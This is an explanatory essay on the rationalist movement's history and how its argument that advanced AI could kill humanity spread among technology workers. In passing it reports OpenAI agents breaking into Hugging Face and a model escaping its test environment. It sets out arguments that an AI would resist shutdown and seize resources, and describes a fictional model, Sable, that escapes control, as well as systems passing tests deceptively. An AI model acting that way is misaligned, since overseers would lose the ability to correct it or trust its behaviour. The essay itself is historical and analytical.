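# Where Technology Workers' Beliefs About AI Catastrophe Came From: The Rationalists, the Post-Rationalists and Their Critics

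## Who the rationalists are, and what the dispute is about

The rationalist community is an online and San Francisco Bay Area movement that grew up around the website LessWrong. Its members set out to reason better, and from the 2000s its leading writers argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Many people who build AI now say it might kill everyone. The dispute is about why they say so and how much of the belief comes from the rationalists.

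The question reached a wide public in September 2026. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models. He had worked for three years there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its abilities. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. Both men fear a later system that improves itself beyond human control, rather than the models then in use. Coxon told CNN that those models carry no risk of extinction,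 as IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported.

Some writers looked for the explanation in the speakers' social circles. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, reviewed the rationalists' history because, he says, the movement's alumni are now asking the public to trust them on AI. Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, traced OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to a common intellectual origin in the movement. Coxon himself instead cited the progress he had watched from inside and an attack that summer in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Both accounts can be true of the same person. An engineer may have read LessWrong at nineteen and watched a model escape its test environment at twenty-seven, and it is hard to see how anyone, including the engineer, could tell how much of the fear came from each.

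### What makes someone a rationalist

The name is slightly misleading, because Descartes and the other philosophical rationalists trusted reason, whereas the modern movement, as Kleske describes it, considers human reason faulty. The faults are cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented. The movement's proposed remedy is largely Bayesian, which means treating beliefs as probabilities and adjusting them by as much as new evidence warrants. *Rationality community*, an entry on a neighbouring movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, also lists existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) among the shared interests. It names Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander as the main influences. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded LessWrong. Alexander made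 his name there and now writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

In 2016 Alexander described the rationalist community as a tribe, meaning people who differed in some ways from their surroundings, found a rallying flag and then developed a culture. They met through LessWrong, and they befriend, employ and date one another. He argued that shared interests don't identify the members, because plenty of people care about being rational and have never met a rationalist, and nearly everyone agrees that Bayesian statistics is useful for some things. He joked that the defining belief is that Yudkowsky is "the rightful caliph". The Alignment Forum's entry *rationalist movement* reproduces the passage. The entry also lists definitions by doctrine, with materialism and utilitarianism among the typical views, and the term "rationalist-adjacent" for people who accept few of the positions but still come to the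 parties.

Alexander's account fits the evidence better than a checklist of doctrines does, but it makes the community's influence harder to measure. If the rationalists have no shared creed, showing that an engineer holds a belief isn't enough to establish that it came from them. One also has to know what the engineer read, whom they knew, and whether they were worried before they encountered the community.

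The community has used several websites. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky moved his essays to LessWrong in 2009. Those essays, known as the Sequences, cover reasoning, bias and AI, and are the community's founding texts. Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, drew away much of the readership after 2013. By 2015 activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its peak, and it recovered only after a relaunch in late 2017, according to the EA Forum's history of the site. The blogs now seem to reach more people than LessWrong, though their readers may just be more willing to answer surveys. 5,975 people filled in the questionnaire behind Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025*.

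The rationalists' offline centre is Berkeley. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found, studies AI risk there, the Center for Applied Rationality runs workshops on thinking, and the non-profit that runs LessWrong has a conference campus. Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese version of Duncan's essay, describes how nearly 500 people filled a Berkeley concert hall in December 2025 for a winter ritual about humanity's possible extinction, with a 28-voice choir. Press accounts take most of their colour from the Berkeley scene, but it is not representative of LessWrong's readers. In the site's 2023 user survey, more than four in five of those who answered the question had never visited the Californian community in person.

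### Neighbours and overlaps

Effective altruism (EA) is the movement that outsiders most often mistake for the rationalists. It uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and it began with charity. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for distant strangers. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to found GiveWell, which analyses how much good a charity does with its money. GiveWell is part of EA's history, not LessWrong's, and it did not start from a fear of AI. The two groups' memberships have since come to overlap. In LessWrong's 2023 poll, 28 per cent of those who answered considered themselves part of EA, 35 per cent chose "sorta", and 37 per cent said no.

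Longtermism is a view rather than a group. It holds that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority, and it came to play a central part in EA as some of the movement's philosophers turned their attention to humanity's future. An effective altruist who gives only to relieve present-day poverty need not accept it, and people can worry about AI without it. If Hubinger is right about the next decade, most of the potential victims are already alive, and ordinary concern for them is enough reason to worry.

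Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. Many early rationalists shared this hope, but Alexander observed that many people in each group do not belong to the other.

The AI safety profession consists of people whose job is to test, understand or control AI systems, in companies, universities, non-profits or government. Hubinger belongs to it, but Coxon, who issued the more famous warning, did not, because his work made models more capable. Most rationalists are outside it too, since only about 16 per cent of those who told LessWrong their field in 2023 worked or studied in AI of any kind.

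Journalists have reasons to merge these groups. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* coined "REL nexus" for rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists together, on the grounds that such people are everywhere among both AI's developers and those warning about it. The term describes who knows whom well enough, but it claims too much as an explanation of belief because it treats a link to any one of these groups as evidence of the views of all three. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation, connected campaigners to effective altruism partly through forum accounts, former employers and political donations. Such links are good evidence that people know each other, but much weaker evidence of where their beliefs came from.

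### The positions in dispute

Four positions recur in the dispute. Rationalists who warn about AI expect it to surpass human intelligence and think nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe. Post-rationalists, many of them former rationalists, find formal reasoning useful but think it cannot guide thought or life by itself. Accelerationists, whose best-known movement is "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, reject this caution and want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. Critics of rationalist ideology, led by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, treat rationalism, effective altruism and five related ideologies as one dangerous bundle, which they call TESCREAL.

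These positions cannot be ranked from most to least frightened of AI, because they do not all answer the same question. Post-rationalism is a view about reasoning, and a person can combine it with almost any forecast. Many of the rationalists' critics also think AI is harmful. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, listed the "out-of-control AI race" among the matters that incoming legislators must urgently address, and blamed the TESCREAL ideologies for driving it.

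### Which technology workers

"Technology workers" is a loose phrase, and claims about one part of the workforce often slide into claims about the rest.

Frontier-lab staff work for the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Coxon was describing these staff when he wrote of "the people building AI", and he drew on experience of only two companies. He wrote that the stakes were well understood at Anthropic, but that many at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed them.

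Academic machine-learning researchers study the same methods as the AI labs and have much of the same technical knowledge. They usually don't have access to the labs' unreleased models or spend their workdays with the labs' staff.

Ordinary software engineers are far more numerous than either group, and most of them do not build AI models. Many now use AI all day. Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that a large and growing share of programmers supervise AI agents that write the code. Using these tools does not make someone a rationalist, and Duncan, one of the rationalists' harsher critics, is himself a software engineer.

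These groups differ in how they came to their jobs as well as in what they see there. Someone who already fears AI has more reason to apply for a safety job at a lab than someone who finds the fear absurd. High levels of worry inside a lab could therefore come from what staff learn at work, whom the lab recruits, or what colleagues repeat to one another. Comparing labs with universities and ordinary software firms helps narrow the possibilities, but only if it is clear who was surveyed in each case.

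### How likely, how important, and what to do

The sentence "I am worried about AI" combines views on how likely catastrophe is, how much that chance should matter, and what anyone should do about it.

The slang term for likelihood is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, though people rarely mean quite the same thing by it. Some count only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of human control, and the period they have in mind ranges from the next ten years to all of the future. Hubinger gave a probability that all humans would die within a stated period. Coxon said what "could" happen by the end of the decade. The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the likelihood of catastrophe, arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through people to a superhuman machine. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter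 To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of models has been plainly more intelligent than the last, and that if this continues, a later generation will surpass humans.

People who give a pollster the same probability of AI catastrophe can still disagree about how much it matters and want quite different things from a government. A 1 per cent chance that AI kills all of roughly 8 billion people gives an expected toll of 80 million deaths, so for someone who reasons this way even a small p(doom) is an emergency. Longtermists also count the generations who would never be born, which makes the figure enormously larger. Someone else may accept 1 per cent as a fair guess but think it too unreliable to use in such a calculation, and so refuse to let it outrank harms that are certain.

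Coxon and Hubinger disagree, however, about policy. Coxon wants the labs to agree on a slower pace and thinks that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, saying that it is trying its best although it has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system. Coxon says his former colleagues believe they must build the technology themselves because no one else will act responsibly. Elon Musk reasoned similarly in 2015, when he helped create OpenAI to guard against the threat he saw in AI. The same fear has led people to found labs, work in them and resign from them, so a person's job is a poor guide to their p(doom). Signing an open letter is not a much better guide. The roughly 1,300 lab employees who signed one in July 2026 called for a slowdown, but readers cannot tell from that how likely any of them thought catastrophe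 was.

### A short chronology

The rationalists' alarm about AI is much older than the technology that now provokes it. Admirers can take this as foresight, and critics can take it as a sign that the conclusion came before the evidence, since the dates alone are consistent with both readings.

- 1990s: The Extropians, a group of technological optimists active largely by mailing list, debate the future of intelligence. Several early rationalists come from their ranks.
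- 2000–2001: Yudkowsky starts the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the year that Huxiu gives as 2000. He opens the SL4 mailing list on superintelligence in 2001, by Kleske's dating.
- 2006: Yudkowsky and Hanson begin writing at Overcoming Bias.
- 2007: Karnofsky and Hassenfeld launch GiveWell. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord ask people to pledge a tenth of their income to fighting global poverty.
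- 2009: Yudkowsky launches LessWrong.
- 2015: Musk and others create OpenAI, while LessWrong is close to its lowest ebb.
- 2017: Google researchers publish the paper that Singal credits with jolting AI into its rapid growth. A new team relaunches LessWrong late in the year.
- 2022: The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of EA, and the movement suffers badly, as Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) relates.
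- 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which becomes a bestseller.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. On the 28th, by The Stanford Review's count, 1,300 employees of American frontier labs sign the letter "Pacing the Frontier".
- September 2026: Coxon resigns on the 8th. Within about a week senior voices in the Trump administration are attacking EA by name, as Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported.

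## How the rationalists came to expect an AI catastrophe

The rationalists' fear of AI began among people who wanted superhuman machines as soon as possible. The Extropians of the 1990s were libertarian transhumanists, and *A Double Feature on the Extropians* lists Yudkowsky, Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among their prominent members. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, with a newsletter, conferences and an email list. *The Subculture*, a history of the scene, reports that some members changed their names, came to events dressed as space colonists and greeted one another with a handshake that ended with their arms raised. They also argued at length, and an archive that Kane describes in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* holds 256,000 messages from twenty years.

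More later ran a cryonics organisation, which freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. He also devised a "Proactionary Principle" to oppose the precautionary principle, as he recalled in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress. So a lifelong opponent of technological caution and the best-known advocate of stopping AI had belonged to the same list. Their membership may explain why both men took superhuman machines seriously, but it can't explain why they disagreed about them.

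### Yudkowsky's first plan

The Extropians' main topic was the Singularity, an idea they took from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He thought human forecasts would stop working after that. Yudkowsky came across the idea in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled thinking first that Vinge was right, and then "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life".

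Yudkowsky's upbringing had made him optimistic about technology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls his father saying that modern regulators would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read a book by Jerry Pournelle that argued against predictions of famine and exhausted resources. In November 1996, aged 17, he announced a new essay to the Extropians. It offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*).

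By 1998 he thought he could do it himself. He told the list that with a computer as powerful as a human brain, and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could have a superhuman intelligence running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) were debating Vinge's idea at the time, and Hanson was already asking for evidence that growth could be so fast.

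In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed that a non-profit institute and volunteer programmers build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, using the intelligence it gains each time to do so again. He wanted it by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He was in a hurry because he feared nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, which he considered the invention most likely to wipe out the human race. He wanted a superhuman intelligence to arrive in time to prevent that. He told supporters to oppose any attempt to regulate AI and to evade the rules if opposition failed, and he mentioned Australia and China as places the project could move to.

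Yudkowsky was thus worried about human extinction before he was worried about AI, which he then expected to prevent it. He trusted AI because he believed, as he later put it, that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality". He argued that if moral truths exist, a superintelligence will discover them and act on them better than people can, and that if there are none, nothing has any value and a disaster would not matter. In either case, he concluded, people should build the machine. The first case is flawed because a machine could work out exactly what morality requires and have no motive to do it.

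### The reversal

Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages, and the early documents record some of them. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he revised in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2000) still thought that superintelligent minds would probably be highly ethical, but he no longer knew whether people would recognise those ethics as kindness. He described a future in which the machines had no particular reason to be fond of humanity and broke people up into spare atoms. He added that the machines might be right to do this, and that people who fully understood the matter might agree. He later devoted his career to preventing this outcome.

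In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated benevolence as an engineering problem. He argued that an AI's psychology would differ from a human's, and that its designers would have to build in goodwill. He called an AI with such goodwill "Friendly". But he did not slow down his work on AI, because he did not yet believe that the designers could fail.

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates that belief to late 2002. In it, Yudkowsky describes looking back at his 1997 proposals and working out what they would have done. He says he had known for years that AI might go wrong, much as a teenager without a seat belt knows that cars crash, but had not felt that "Nature was allowed to kill me". His careful arguments for pressing on now struck him as arguments for stepping on ground that might hide a landmine. Rival projects told him that if he stopped to work on safety, someone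 less careful would build AI first. He replied that being the best project available would not save anyone if the best was not good enough. He resolved to build nothing until he knew positively that it was safe.

Yudkowsky wrote this recollection six years afterwards, while teaching his readers how to admit error, and the tidy moment of insight suits that lesson. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, even dates it to 2003. But the general direction of his change of mind is not in doubt, because his earlier, enthusiastic texts survive. He now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

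People draw opposite lessons from Yudkowsky's reversal. It counts in his favour that he gave up a cause he had been raised in and had founded an institute to serve. But he had been extremely confident and wrong, and he was soon extremely confident again. In 2008 a reader asked him how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current views. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, raised the same concern, citing his early forecasts about nanotechnology. Its author later wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

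### From SL4 to the Sequences

The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had founded in 2000 to speed up AI development, changed direction with him. He gathered an audience on the SL4 mailing list, named for Shock Level 4, the top of a scale of how startling ideas about the future are. He started the list because he thought most people could not think coherently about technology far above their own shock level. Anyone who joined had therefore already decided not to dismiss an idea for being strange.

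One early member describes the result in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*. The main subject was whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI as broadly capable as a person, would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The member was eventually convinced, though others never were. Many of those who were convinced then found that they reasoned too badly to help. Yudkowsky grew so frustrated with this member's attempts at basic probability that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem.

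LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* gives a similar account. Yudkowsky failed to teach the list's members to use the theorem and withdrew to do AI safety research alone. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he wrote the Sequences to teach the reasoning skills that such research requires, so that enough people could share the work.

Yudkowsky reached his conclusion about AI before he wrote the Sequences. He says that his "training as a rationalist began" with the shock of 2002, and he wrote most of the Sequences several years later, partly to recruit people who could act on that conclusion. This doesn't make the lessons wrong. Most of them are about evidence, words and self-deception, and a reader can accept them without thinking about AI. But people who learned to reason from the Sequences learned from someone who already had a conclusion about AI and thought that good reasoning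 led to it.

### The argument

The oldest part of the argument predates the rationalists. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine clever enough to improve itself would keep finding more improvements to make and leave human intelligence far behind. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky added reasons to think that the explosion would kill people unless someone prevented it. For years he spread these reasons over hundreds of posts. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* that anyone who wanted a clear statement of the case had to construct it themselves. The argument has five main premises.

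**Intelligence is the ability to steer outcomes.** As a young man, Yudkowsky refused to define intelligence because he had watched AI researchers define it as something easy and then build that. He wanted "something powerful enough to take stars apart for raw material", he wrote in *My Best and Worst Mistake*, and he later judged that leaving the term vague had allowed sloppy reasoning. By 2008 he had settled on optimisation, the power to push the world into states that rank high among an agent's preferences. This power can be measured in bits. An agent exerts 10 bits if only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is as good by its preferences as the one it achieves, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. The definition doesn't require consciousness or wisdom. It also allows people to predict an outcome without predicting the steps towards it, as a novice can predict that a chess champion will win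 without being able to predict the champion's moves.

**Goals are independent of intelligence.** A machine could be brilliant at making paperclips, understand that people think this is a stupid aim, and keep making them. Bostrom later named this idea the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky believed the opposite in the 1990s, and most of his reversal consisted of accepting this idea.

The thesis concerns what is possible, and Goertzel objected that this did not show what was likely. As he restated the argument, an AI without a provably Friendly design would have a mind drawn from the vast majority of possible minds, few of which would care to keep humans around. He wrote that the conclusion followed from the premises, but he did not accept the premises. He argued that engineers build minds for human purposes and would bring them up among people, rather than picking them at random. Yudkowsky replied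 that suitable minds are so rare that good intentions, without an exact understanding of how to build one, would be about as likely to succeed as a lottery ticket.

**Most goals give an AI reasons to survive and acquire resources.** A machine whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi will calculate fewer if someone switches it off and more if it has more computers, so it has reasons to resist being switched off and to acquire more computers, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this argument in 2008. *Singularity Principles*, a later outline of the subject, applies it to a superintelligence with "any goal at all". On this premise, an AI could kill people without malice, because human bodies and farmland are made of atoms it could use. The premise is most plausible for a system that makes long plans to pursue an open-ended goal,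 and much less plausible for one that answers a question and stops.

Hanson thought the premise overlooked how people already handle conflicts of interest. Most of us are surrounded by strangers who want our money and do not share our values, and we survive because law, property and trade make robbery a poor choice. He saw no reason why machines should be outside such arrangements, and defended applying ordinary economics to them. Yudkowsky replied that these arrangements hold among parties who need or can harm one another. A superintelligence that could replace human workers and defeat human police would have little reason to abide by them.

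**An AI could improve itself very fast.** This premise was the main subject of the 2008 debate, and it has a longer history than the others. Yudkowsky illustrated it in the 1990s with a simple calculation. Suppose researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point computing power would be infinite.

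Hanson replied in 1998 that the world's population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shrunk to match. He added that if the number of hardware researchers doubled next year, nobody would expect chips to improve twice as fast. Yudkowsky conceded that the calculation was an illustration, not a plausible future. But he still held that once technology raises intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress there has already been, and that this kind of feedback leads to extremes.

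Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it at Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden explosion of ability. Haggstrom (2013) summarised Yudkowsky's scenario as a spiral that within "perhaps weeks or even hours" produces an AI able to take over the world. Hanson partly agreed. He noted that the world economy had doubled roughly every thousand years under farming and every fifteen or so under industry, and he thought machine minds might cut that to months or weeks. But he denied that a single project could leap ahead of everyone else.

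Hanson opened with an imaginary investment pitch. A company called UberTool claims to have a set of tools so good at improving one another that it will stop selling them, develop them in secret and emerge in control of much of the economy. Hanson argued that hardly anyone would invest, because real firms depend on thousands of suppliers and their discoveries leak. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The tools were excellent, but his laboratory gained no such control. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had improved only the equipment and not the brains that did nearly all the work, whereas an AI would be rewriting the part that does the inventing.

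Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a pile of uranium, which either just stays warm or sustains a chain reaction. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, each neutron that split an atom led to an average of 1.0006 more, so the reaction grew exponentially. At 0.9994 it would have died away. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to either die out or explode in the same way, and thought the steady growth familiar to economists was unlikely.

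They also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson thought it was mostly a large stock of knowledge, which takes years to accumulate and which AIs could buy from one another. For this reason he defended Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into the design of minds would matter most, and that differently designed AIs would find it hard to use one another's knowledge. As evidence, he argued that humans had not undergone many times more natural selection than chimpanzees, yet a modest change in their brains led to agriculture and moon landings.

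Much of the argument was about method, and Hanson and Yudkowsky each wrote a post about why they disagreed. Hanson distrusted any abstraction that had not already worked on past cases. Yudkowsky thought past cases were a poor guide when the process that produced them was about to change. In a 2013 report he cited the Lucas critique, an economist's warning that statistical regularities can disappear when the structure underlying them changes. This is a reasonable answer to someone who extrapolates a growth curve, but it also makes the prediction of an explosion hard to test, because any trend that doesn't show one can be said to come from before the change.

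The AI that companies built doesn't match either man's picture very closely. It takes huge quantities of data and hardware, and several firms have kept pace with one another, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to one brilliant program written in a basement. But one general method of learning produced most of the abilities, without anyone typing in facts, and Yudkowsky's instinct was better on that point. He has said that deep learning advanced faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. The feedback they disagreed about would show its full strength only when AI systems do most of the research on AI, which neither man could observe in 2008.

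**Human values are hard to specify.** This premise answers people who accept the other four but propose simply giving the machine good goals. Yudkowsky's favourite illustration was a wish that goes wrong. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have a device that grants wishes. You ask it to get her as far from the building as possible. The gas main explodes and flings her body down the street. You also wanted her alive and unhurt, without a stranger being killed to save her, and the list of such conditions has no obvious end. He argued in 2009 that leaving out one item could ruin the result. A machine that understood everything about human happiness except that people get bored might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

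Many readers now find this the most dated premise, because language models clearly understand that the mother should be alive. Yudkowsky's claim was always about what a machine would pursue, but his examples made it easy to mistake for a claim about what a machine would understand. The 2025 book presents the argument differently.

An argument with five steps can be weaker than it looks. If someone gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. Yudkowsky replied in a debate post, "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.", that many different routes lead to the same disaster, so multiplying along one of them understates the danger. He also thought the conclusion was a less bold and specific forecast than it sounds, because the distance between a dull person and Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds, and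 it would be a strange coincidence if machines stopped improving within it. This is quite a good argument that AI will surpass people, but a weaker one that it will kill them.

Some outsiders thought the exercise too speculative to begin. A writer on Econlib agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson took the idea seriously at all, arguing that we learn more about the world from observation than from imagination.

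### Why readers found it persuasive

The Sequences taught habits that made the argument easier to accept, and the one rationalists prize most is Bayesian updating. Under Bayes' theorem, the updated odds of a claim are the earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer says Yudkowsky's guide helped him understand the theorem, or gave him the illusion that he did.

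Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will escape human control. Three colleagues she respects each tell her they are afraid of it. She judges each warning four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her odds start at 1 to 99. The first warning makes them 4 to 99, the second 16 to 99 and the third 64 to 99, which is a probability of 64/163, or about 39 per cent. Each step was correct, and together they took her from nearly dismissing the danger to thinking it almost as likely as not.

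Now suppose that all three colleagues got their fear from the same essay. She has one piece of evidence, which she has heard three times. The odds are 4 to 99 and the probability is 4/103, or about 4 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives the right answer in both cases, but it cannot tell her which case she is in. For that she has to know where her colleagues' beliefs came from, and in a community whose members read the same blogs and share houses, that is difficult to find out. (Post-rationalists went on to attack the whole practice of putting such numbers on beliefs.)

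A second habit was distrust of one's ordinary reactions. Yudkowsky liked to cite an experiment in which researchers asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was 80 dollars for 2,000 birds, 78 dollars for 20,000 and 88 dollars for 200,000. People seemed to be responding to the image of one oily bird and ignoring the number. If people feel much the same about thousands of birds as about hundreds of thousands, they are unlikely to feel the difference between a war and extinction. Yudkowsky was equally suspicious of the sense that an idea is absurd, because heavier-than-air flight had once seemed absurd too.

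This is good advice about birds, but with AI it removes a check, because a feeling of absurdity sometimes reflects real knowledge that a person can't put into words. Someone who has learned to overrule that feeling will follow both true and false arguments further than other people do.

Rationalists admire people who follow an argument all the way to its conclusion. The software designer Matuschak, in *Rationalist*, describes their outlook as "highly analytical" and "bullet-biting", which means accepting an unwelcome conclusion when one cannot fault the premises. This habit has led members to some very odd ideas, among them Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a vengeful future AI that Yudkowsky banned from LessWrong. It also makes them easy to persuade with arguments they cannot refute. A person with an ordinary trust in common sense would treat failing to find a mistake in an argument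 for doom as only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

Yudkowsky did set a limit on how far he would follow such calculations. In 2007 he described a problem he called Pascal's mugging, after the philosopher Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use magical powers to kill more people than ordinary notation can express. He is almost certainly lying. But if you multiply even a tiny probability by a large enough number of deaths, the product will outweigh your five dollars, and the mugger can always name a larger number. Yudkowsky had no agreed solution, but he wrote that he would rather doubt his own understanding of rationality than hand over the money.

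Critics often accuse people who fear AI of falling for this trick. The charge fits someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion and wants to reorganise society anyway. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe is likely and has rejected arguments for AI safety that depend on tiny probabilities and vast stakes. It also doesn't obviously fit someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent, since people insure their houses against smaller risks.

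### The case in 2025

The most complete popular statement of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, every human will die.

The book begins from a fact about modern AI that Yudkowsky did not have in 2008. Engineers set up billions of numbers and let an automatic process adjust them repeatedly until the outputs improve, instead of writing the model's behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies grow AI rather than craft it. Nobody chooses the goals that form inside the model or can yet read them reliably from the numbers.

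So the main difficulty is now instilling any chosen value in an AI, rather than writing down human values. Evolution shaped our ancestors to like sweet food because sugar provided energy, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost none. An AI trained to be helpful may likewise end up wanting something that went along with helpfulness during training but no longer does later. This could happen even if the AI understands what people want. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who defended the book distinguished between knowing what your creator wants and wanting to do it.

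Yudkowsky and Soares argue that whatever a superintelligence wants, keeping billions of people alive and free is unlikely to be the best way to get it. They do not claim to know what it would want or how it would win, and they again compare it to a chess player whose moves nobody can foresee. As an illustration, they tell one story in which a model named Sable escapes its company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and releases a disease. The book relies much less than the 2008 posts on an AI that transforms itself overnight, so a reader who sided with Hanson on that question could still accept most of it.

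The argument depends heavily on the analogy with evolution, which is open to challenge. Engineers can plan ahead, and they can test a system's motives and try again, while natural selection could do neither with humans. The book replies that engineers' tests come too early, because they can only learn from a system that is too weak to kill them. One that is strong enough may behave differently, or may recognise a test and pass it for reasons of its own. Spacecraft designers face a milder version of the problem, because they can't repair a probe after launch, and they lose probes. How convincing this reply is depends on how much a weak system's behaviour reveals about a strong one's, and neither analogy can settle that.

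The book therefore calls for an international treaty to stop the work. Governments would monitor every collection of AI chips above a threshold, which could be as low as eight of the best processors of 2024, and would be ready to destroy a data centre that defied the ban. The treaty would have to cover Australia and China, where Yudkowsky had been prepared to take his own project in 1999 to get away from regulators.

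## How the argument reached the AI companies

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Twelve years earlier, the Singularity Institute had its offices in four Berkeley apartments, and few people who worked on AI took its argument seriously. Conferences, rich donors, a Harry Potter story, a blog and an Oxford philosopher all helped spread the argument. They often reached the same people, so it is seldom possible to tell which one persuaded them.

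### Conferences and donors

The institute and Stanford University held the first Singularity Summit in 2006, with money from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. The San Francisco Chronicle described it as a coming-out party for transhumanism. Speakers over the years included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to superhuman machines, so guests could easily leave more excited about AI than frightened of it.

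Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to create Skype, was frightened of an AI disaster. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, is an edited record of his call with GiveWell's co-founder. Tallinn put the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits and said that the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He valued the Summit as a place to spread the idea, because the AI developers he met often hadn't come across it. Moshe Looks, whom Tallinn described as Google's lead developer of AGI, was an exception. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". The transcript is good evidence about Tallinn and fairly good evidence about Looks, but very limited evidence about the rest of Google.

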